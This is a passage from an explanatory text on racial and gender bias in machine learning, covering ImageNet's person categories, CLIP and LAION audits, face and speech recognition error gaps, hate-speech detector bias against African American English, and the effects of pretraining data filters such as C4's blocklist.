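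The creators withdrew the collection in the summer of 2020 and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they said the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to check. Each picture was only 32 by 32 pixels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that the collection's size, its great advantage, had become the reason nobody could repair it.

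### ImageNet's 2,832 kinds of person

ImageNet, a larger influence on image recognition, also took its categories from WordNet. It had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its creators checked their images more carefully. Only about 10% of the images that search engines returned matched the category, so the creators paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to select the ones that did. This process could catch a picture of a dog under "Burmese cat" but not a bad category, because the workers were asked whether a picture matched a word, not whether anyone should use the word for a person.

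The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these categories in 2019 with ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled photographs with a classifier trained on ImageNet's pictures of people. Visitors uploaded portraits of themselves, and some got back racial slurs or accusations of crime. Crawford and Paglen built the website as a demonstration to expose the categories, not as a measurement. They also objected to inferring what people are like from their looks. In Prabhu and Birhane's summary of the argument, this practice risks reviving physiognomy, the discredited belief that a face reveals character.

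ImageNet's own team reached a similar conclusion about most of the categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team had tried to leave out slurs in 2009 by removing every category that WordNet's definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur", but WordNet had not marked all the slurs. For the new review, 12 graduate students went through the 2,832 categories for people and flagged both insults and sensitive categories, such as sexual orientation and religion, which can cause offence when applied to a stranger.

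| Decision | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 |
| Safe, but hard to recognise in a picture | 1,081 |
| Safe and recognisable | 158 |
| Total | 2,832 |

The unsafe categories held 600,040 images, slightly more than half of ImageNet's pictures of people. Yang and colleagues planned to remove them all and recommended training only on 158 of the remaining categories. The other 1,081 include words like "philanthropist", which are harmless in themselves. But a worker picking out philanthropists from a page of portraits can only guess from clothes, age, sex and skin colour, and a network trained on those guesses learns the stereotypes behind them.

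The damage was smaller than the number of images suggests, because most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories. Only three of those described people (scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players), so a classifier trained on this subset could not label anyone with a slur. But Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent-ML-Images, another collection based on WordNet, still contained at least 315 of the categories that ImageNet's team had rejected, including "bad person".

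### Captions in place of labels

Newer image models learn from captions and have no fixed list of labels to clean. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. CLIP is trained on many pictures with their captions, and each training step adjusts the networks to increase the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption and reduce its similarity to the other captions. The user can then write any labels, and CLIP picks the one whose text is most similar to the picture.

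A small difference in similarity can produce a confident label, because the usual procedure multiplies each cosine similarity by 100 before applying softmax.

| Text | Cosine with the picture | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a criminal" | 0.24 | 88% |
| "A photo of a human being" | 0.22 | 12% |
| "A photo of an animal" | 0.19 | 0.6% |

All three texts fit the picture about equally well, but "criminal" gets by far the largest share. If the user had also offered "a photo of a man in a grey shirt", that text might have had a cosine similarity of 0.30 and received nearly the whole share. The answer therefore depends on which texts the user offers as well as on what CLIP has learned.

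OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, says that these pairs were unfiltered and that CLIP learned many social biases from them. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's own audit, which tested the model on 10,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups. The available labels were 14 combinations of race and sex (such as a Black man or a white woman), four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three labels about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

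| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Six years after Google's apology to Alciné, CLIP gave non-human labels to about one in seven Black people, a far higher share than in any other group, but it gave crime labels most often to white people. This may be partly because of the other labels it could choose from. Captions often don't mention that someone is white, so "white man" may have been a poor match for pictures of white men, making CLIP more likely to choose "suspicious person".

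Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of the list of labels. People under 20 had received the offensive labels most often, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the model again without changing its weights. Among people aged 10 to 19, the share with a non-human or crime-related label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. About half of these labels had been assigned only because the list contained no better option, and any developer who writes a careless list can bring them back.

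### Whether more data helps

Outsiders cannot inspect the pictures that OpenAI used to train CLIP, so most independent audits use collections from LAION, a German non-profit. LAION took pictures and captions from Common Crawl and used CLIP to discard pairs that did not match. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and its successor, LAION-5B, includes 2.3 billion with English captions. Developers had hoped that more data would dilute the bad examples.

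In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of captions from two LAION collections of captioned pictures. It flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of at least 12% after allowing for sampling error. At these rates, the full collections would contain about 1.2 million and 8 million flagged captions. LAION had accepted slightly worse matches between pictures and captions for the larger collection, which may have let in more poor-quality pages.

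The classifier made mistakes. For example, a caption pleading for a pair of trousers to be burned scored above the cutoff. But the same classifier scored both collections, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

Birhane and colleagues then compared models of the same design trained on different amounts of data. They tested the models on portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The possible labels were "human being" and the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's audit. In a large model, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% with the smaller dataset to 77.4% with the larger one, and the share of Black women rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

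*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of 14 models, complicated this result. It found that more data made the ape labels less likely, and that its effect on the "criminal" label depended on the size of the model. The table combines both studies' results for Black men.

| Model | Labelled "criminal", smaller collection | Labelled "criminal", larger collection |
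|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32) | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| Small (ViT-B/16) | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The alarming result for the large design comes from a single model trained on the larger collection. Several of the 14 models are copies saved at slightly different points of the same training run, so they are not 14 independent tests. More data may make large models worse, but one model could also differ by chance.

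The choice of labels inflated all these numbers. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the only harmless label was probably a poor match for everyone. One of the small models, when trained on the smaller collection, also labelled 63% of white men and 42% of Asian men "criminal". The choice of labels can explain much of this high overall rate, but not the gap between Black and white men, who wore the same shirt and had the same expression. With more data, the small model gave both groups the label much less often, but the gap fell only from 26 percentage points to 23.

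More data may also teach a model subtler prejudices. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the impressions people form of strangers' characters from their faces. CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler biases in these impressions, and the relationships among the biases were closer to those found in people. CLIP models learn to match pictures with what people write about them, so this resemblance is a sign of successful training.

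### What the 2025 and 2026 audits found

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 after researchers found harmful content in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) examined who appears in the cleaned version. They took about a million links and found 79,902 usable faces. Fewer than half of the links still led to the right picture. Two programs for estimating race both classified 50% to 60% of the people as white. Black, Indian and Latino people were underrepresented compared with an equal split between the groups. The multilingual part of the collection was only slightly more diverse than the English part.

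These programs make more errors on some groups than on others, so the exact shares are uncertain. In its developers' tests, one of them was right about 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of the rest. But the white majority is large, and both programs found it. Removing harmful content from a collection does not correct this imbalance, because an ordinary holiday picture of a white family is not harmful.

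In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million people in the older LAION-400M collection by apparent race and sex. To study how captions differed between groups, they found the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole collection.

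| Perceived group | Change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A 206% increase roughly triples the share, for example from 2% to 6%. Captions of pictures showing Middle Eastern people were also the most negative in tone. When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than a suspect. CLIP can still learn to associate the people pictured with crime, because its training only matches each whole picture with its whole caption.

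Girrbach and colleagues labelled race with a classifier they had built, which gave no clear answer for more than half of the people. On a sample, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was far from perfectly. The classifier may also account for some of the association. If it had learned to recognise Middle Eastern people partly from settings common in war reporting, it would label more people as Middle Eastern in pictures with violent captions.

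Girrbach and colleagues also measured how much of a model's bias the captions could predict. For more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained the word. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP models associated the word with women. A straight line through the data predicted about 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. The result was similar for Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Counts of which words appear with which pictures therefore account for most of the bias, although training can add to it and indirect associations may also matter. The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared in captions of pictures of people who were not white.

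## Face, speech and hate-speech recognition that fails more often for Black people

A recognition system can treat people unequally without producing an offensive word. It may mistake a woman for a man, transcribe speech incorrectly or flag a harmless post as hate speech more often for Black people than for white people. One screenshot is enough to reveal a racist photo label, but one incorrect transcription proves little, because every system makes some mistakes about everyone. Detecting this kind of fault requires comparing error rates across many examples from each group.

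### Guessing the sex of 1,270 politicians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test collection and 86.2% of another, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

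| Share whose sex the program got wrong | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Across the whole collection, Microsoft's program was wrong 6.3% of the time, Face++'s 10.0% and IBM's 12.1%. The older collections would have produced even lower error rates. In one of them, the US government's IJB-A, 4.4% of the people were darker women and 59.4% were lighter men. With that mix, the error rates in the table would average about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. A company that tested its program only on such a collection would have had little reason to look for a problem.

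The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could also have caused errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one in the other groups. The comparison includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them may not have been zero, but picture quality cannot explain most of the gap.

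The cause is less certain, because the companies did not say what pictures they had trained on. If their training data resembled the test collections, the programs had seen few darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour may not have been the only cause, since the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen, to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Public criticism probably helped the first three companies improve, although they also knew by then how the test worked. Microsoft said it had both collected more varied training pictures and improved the classifier, so its lower error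 rate does not show which change mattered more.

### When two strangers look like the same person

Police use a different kind of program, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each face into a list of numbers, computes how similar the lists are and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a cutoff. A program trained on few Black faces may give different Black people similar lists, so a cutoff that works well for white faces will produce too many false matches for Black faces.

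The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms for a 2019 report. In comparisons of two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. If an algorithm falsely matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of white faces and 30 in 10,000 pairs of Black faces, comparing a suspect's photograph with those of 1,000 innocent people of the same race would produce an average of 0.1 false matches for a white suspect and three for a Black suspect. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a program wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter's.

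The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and it was very small for some of the most accurate ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show the usual higher rate of false matches for Asian faces. This suggests that training data mattered, since those developers had probably trained their algorithms on more Asian faces.

### Twice as many wrong words

Speech recognition programs turn sound into text for phone assistants, subtitles and medical dictation. Researchers usually measure their mistakes by the word error rate:

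(substituted words + omitted words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

If someone says "my mother was a nurse" and the program writes "my brother was nurse", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the error rate is 2 out of 5 words, or 40%.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. The error rate was above 50%, which makes a transcript close to useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings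 and 1.6% of the white speakers' recordings.

The speech recognition errors followed dialect more closely than race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used about four times as many of these features per word, and their median error rate was 38%.

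Speech recognisers of that time consisted mainly of an acoustic model, which identified the speaker's sounds, and a language model, which helped choose the words. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the commercial systems, so they used public language models such as GPT-2 as stand-ins. On average, the Black speakers' words were slightly easier for GPT-2 to predict, perhaps because they used fewer different words. "He a pastor" was much harder for it to predict than "he's a pastor", but such phrases were too rare to reverse the average.

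To test the acoustic part, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had both said.

| Word error rate on identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The speakers said the same words, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the higher error rate for Black speakers. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the companies had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

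One weakness is that the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by comparing speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate across four commercial services was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. But each group had only four speakers, IBM's service showed no gap between the groups, and the researchers ran the tests in 2022.

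These mistakes also change how people talk. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that African American users felt "othered" when a device misunderstood them. Many adjusted their speech to be understood, so a company that trains on recordings of its users will collect fewer examples of their normal speech.

### Better transcripts, larger ratios

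Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Every model had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. The table shows six of the nine models.

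| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR 1.7B made the fewest mistakes for Black speakers of all nine models, yet it made three times as many for them as for white speakers. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had nearly equal error rates for the two groups, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A Black user would still get better transcripts from Qwen, so the ratio of error rates alone is a poor guide to which model to choose.

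The Granite, Canary and Qwen models use a large language model to write the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues had expected this to widen the racial gap, because such models are trained mostly on standard written English, but they concluded that it did not. However, their measure divides the highest group error rate by the lowest, and for Whisper the lowest was that of Asian speakers. Comparing Black speakers directly with white speakers gives ratios of 1.3 to 3.7 for the five models that use a large language model and 1.1 to 1.8 for the three Whisper models. It is therefore still reasonable to suspect that large language models widen the gap, although differences in training data may explain the result.

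Reading aloud from a script also hides the effect of grammar. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African Americans: dropping the last consonant of a cluster ("tes" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). The dropped consonant mostly affected the transcription of that one word. The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, so grammar contributes to the problem as well as pronunciation, the cause the 2020 study had suggested. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, but neither clearly made the other worse.

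Larger versions of the same models made fewer errors overall, but the two features did not consistently hurt their accuracy any less. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for regional and foreign accents, though it did not test African American English. Across 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025, the gap between mainstream American English and the accent recognised worst narrowed clearly in only two of eight test collections. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports took accents into account, so a new model could get much worse at recognising a minority accent without its developer noticing.

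### How annotators' judgements become a classifier's rule

If annotators mistakenly label a friendly greeting as an insult in a hate-speech detector's training data, a detector that makes the same mistake scores well.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give an example from Perspective API. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95%. They also studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate-speech database, so it could include ordinary tweets containing words that Black speakers use among themselves without insult.

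A classifier trained on that collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not marked as offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for the other tweets (87.5%). Accuracy can be high despite many false flags when most tweets are marked as offensive. Suppose annotators marked 90 of 100 tweets as offensive, and the classifier flags 89 of these and five of the ten harmless ones. It is right about 94% of the tweets, but flags half of the harmless ones.

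The 46.3% figure probably understates the problem, because it was calculated as if the annotators' labels were all correct. If annotators had marked some friendly tweets as offensive, flagging those tweets counted as correct.

The same classifier also rated tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. It gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. This comparison doesn't rely on a program to guess dialect, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found a bias against African American English in all of them, so the problem was not limited to one group of annotators.

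### What changed when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested how annotators contribute to bias in hate-speech recognition in an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group was also told which dialect the tweet was probably in, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

| Tweets in African American English | "Yes, offensive to anyone" | "Yes, offensive to me" |
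|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Told the dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Told the likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same, so about a quarter of the "offensive to anyone" answers depended on the workers not having information about the speaker. The experiment cannot settle which answers were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. But it does show that people labelling a tweet judge the speaker they imagine as well as the words.

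Annotators' labels also vary with their own beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A detector trained on their labels would silence some Black users while leaving up attacks on them.

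Newer detectors have some of the same weaknesses. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. They also flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that objected to hate speech, but missed hate speech that did not name its target. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. *How AI Fails* tested an open classifier and found that its "identity hate" score was on average 8.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English, a much larger gap than in its general toxicity score.

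In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence described how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman singing about sex. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and only two students judged them, so the 91.3% is not an ordinary error rate. The study tested mentions of groups rather than dialect, so Törnberg's experiment with language models as annotators is better evidence on dialect.

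### How 67% becomes 100%

A classifier can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. Suppose 67% of the cooks in the training pictures are women, and the classifier must label blurred pictures that give no clue to the cook's sex. A network that has learned the data perfectly gives "woman" a probability of 67% for each picture. If it must choose one label, always choosing "woman" is the most accurate option, but this raises the share of women from 67% in the data to 100% in the output. Choosing labels at random in the right proportions would preserve the 67%, but only 56% of the labels would be correct (0.67² + 0.33²).

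A picture usually gives some clue to whether the person in it is a man or a woman. In this example, the odds before looking at the person are about two to one in favour of a woman, so the program labels the person a man only if the evidence for a man is more than twice as strong as the evidence for a woman. With a balanced collection, the evidence for a man would only have to be stronger. The extra errors therefore fall on men whose appearance is ambiguous or whose pictures are poor.

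Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). Women made up about 67% of the people cooking in their training pictures but 84% in the program's answers. The researchers then kept the same data and trained network and changed only the last step, requiring the answers as a whole to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This reduced the amplification by 47.5% in one task and 40.5% in another, with almost no loss of accuracy.

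Majority votes and classifiers can amplify annotators' judgements in the same way. If 60% of annotators would call a certain greeting offensive, a majority of five will do so about 68% of the time. A classifier that learns this share and flags everything above 50% will flag the greeting every time, even though 40% of annotators would see nothing wrong with it.

### Is the data or the design at fault?

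In June 2020, Twitter users noticed that PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens blurred faces, had turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training pictures, which mostly showed white people. He wrote that the same program would make everyone look African if researchers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on AI ethics, replied that biased data does not explain all the harms of machine learning. LeCun answered that he had meant this particular program, and agreed that the training objective and the way people use a system can also cause bias.

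Even with PULSE, the data were only part of the cause. The program searches the faces that an image generator can produce for one that would look like the blurred picture if shrunk. The artist Mario Klingemann wrote a different search for the same generator and got faces that were not white, whereas PULSE's search favoured the kind of face most common in the generator's training data.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that data are not the only cause of algorithmic bias. She wrote that developers cannot balance a dataset for every group because they often do not know who is in it and cannot foresee every group that matters. Some of their design choices also shift errors from one group to another while the data stay the same. For example, engineers often delete most of a network's weights so that it can run on a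 phone. Deleting weights that matter only for rare cases seems harmless because those weights have little effect on the average loss. In Hooker's earlier experiments, networks cut down this way kept nearly the same overall accuracy but got worse at recognising uncommon kinds of examples.

The evidence supports LeCun's view that many of these gaps begin in the training data, but it also supports Gebru and Hooker's view that better data alone will not close them. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a recogniser on selected recordings of the dialect reduced its relative disparity by 38.9%, which left more than half of the gap. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which the recogniser did better on some dialects than on others even though the training data were balanced between them.

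Zhao and colleagues showed that changes to the design can help even when the data stay the same. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, 2020) describes another example, in which a detector is trained against a second network that tries to recognise African American English from the detector's internal numbers. Training rewards the detector for making this harder, so it relies less on dialect, and it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless texts.

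Collecting more data could make hate-speech detectors worse. If the same annotators labelled a million more tweets under the same instructions, the classifier would learn to reproduce their misreadings more precisely. The developer would have to change who labels the tweets or what the labellers know about the speaker, which are choices about design as well as data.

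## Removing offensive material before training

A language model learns mostly from unlabelled text, unlike a hate-speech detector, which learns from labelled examples. Developers can delete offensive pages before pretraining so that the model never learns to predict them. The collection is too large for people to read, so a program has to choose which pages to delete, and it will miss some offensive pages and delete some harmless ones.

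### From a web crawl to a training set

Filtering starts with the choice of sources. OpenAI, for instance, excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums from GPT-2's data. Google built C4, a collection of English text for training its T5 models, entirely from pages that Common Crawl gathered in April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined how later filtering steps reduced that text.

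The crawl contained about 1.1 billion English documents. Simple rules dropped lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, among other things, which left 395 million documents. A filter then removed every document that contained any word from a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which left 365 million. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed.

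A blocklist of this kind removes a page regardless of what it says about the listed word, and it is more likely to remove long documents. If a listed word appears at random once in every 20,000 words, a 300-word page has a 1.5% chance of containing one, and a 60,000-word book has a 95% chance. In C4, the blocklist removed less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the text.

Many developers now use classifiers as well, and delete every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

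### What a good filter does to a billion documents

Suppose that 1% of a billion documents are toxic, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 9 million of the 10 million toxic documents, but also 19.8 million of the 990 million harmless ones. About 69% of the deleted documents are harmless, because harmless documents are so common that even a 2% error rate removes more of them than toxic ones.

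Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows show invented results for a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Toxic documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Total removed | Harmless share of those removed | Toxic documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 8.0 million | 25% | 4 million |
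| Middle | 90% | 2% | 28.8 million | 69% | 1 million |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 108.9 million | 91% | 100,000 |

Losing 2% of the harmless text would hardly matter if the filter deleted every group's writing at the same rate. But if 1% of the harmless documents were in a minority dialect, a filter could delete 40% of those and only 1.6% of the others, and still delete about 2% overall.

### Whose text disappears

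Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate which variety of English each document was in, and found that C4's blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English, 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, and 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. The program was trained on tweets, so it may misclassify longer web pages, but such errors are unlikely to produce a gap this large.

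Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished C4 collection were in African American English. Judging from the removal rate, the share was only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist was not the main reason for the low figure. The web crawl and the earlier rules had already left very little. The blocklist removed two-fifths of the remaining documents in the dialect, but a model trained on C4 would have seen few examples even without the blocklist.

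In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, about 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, which the list was meant to catch. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages mentioning any other identity they checked. In a small sample of deleted pages that they read, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The researchers recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

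The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues tested C4's list again, along with a list of slurs and two classifiers. Among sentences flagged by at least one of these four filters, C4's list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. For women and men, the shares were 61.4% and 47.3%. These differences show that the list responds to some groups more than others, but the shares don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence about a woman or a man is to be deleted, because the comparison includes only flagged sentences. The list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people than of those mentioning people who are not transgender, probably because it has few words about transgender people.

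The audit's two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. Like the audit's similar figure for guardrails, this comes from a sample with many disputed sentences, so it is not an ordinary error rate. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences, so a developer who wants a more accurate filter first has to decide whose judgement it should match.

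### Less abuse, and less ability to recognise it

Filtering reduces offensive output. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) took C4 without its blocklist, removed documents that scored above different thresholds on Perspective API, and trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the resulting versions. They then measured how much toxic text each model wrote, and fine-tuned it to test how well it could recognise toxic text and answer questions on other subjects. The table gives the average change from the model trained on unfiltered text.

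| Documents removed if they score above | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed nearly 40% of the training text. It also made the model worse at recognising toxic language. The score fell most, from 84.2 to 75.6, on a test whose examples were written to fool detectors. It fell by less than a point on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly slur-free hateful statements. Training on less text may explain some of the decline in question answering.

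C4's word list reduced toxic output by 25.6% but removed 21% of the text, whereas a Perspective threshold of 0.7 achieved about the same reduction by removing only 14%.

All these filters may look better than they are, because the same tool, Perspective, chose the documents to delete and scored the models' output. A model trained this way has learned to avoid what Perspective recognises. Hateful text that Perspective misses would have stayed in the training data, and the test would have missed similar text in the output.

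The filter also reduced toxicity by a smaller proportion when a model was given something offensive to continue. With the strictest threshold, the toxicity measure fell from 41.8 to 19.8 on harmless openings and from 84.6 to 55.0 on toxic ones. This would be expected if the model matches the tone of its context, because it still learns to do so from the hostile pages that remain.

When Longpre and colleagues instead deleted the least toxic 8% of the documents, recognition of toxic text improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%. They suggested that developers building moderation tools should filter this way. A chatbot developer wants a model that produces little toxic text but can still recognise it, because an assistant has to recognise an insult in order to object to it.

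Quality filters do not solve the problem either. One that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books improved most other results but raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Books are well written but also contain a lot of swearing, violence and sex, so a filter that selects for good prose will keep that material too.

### Why stereotypes survive

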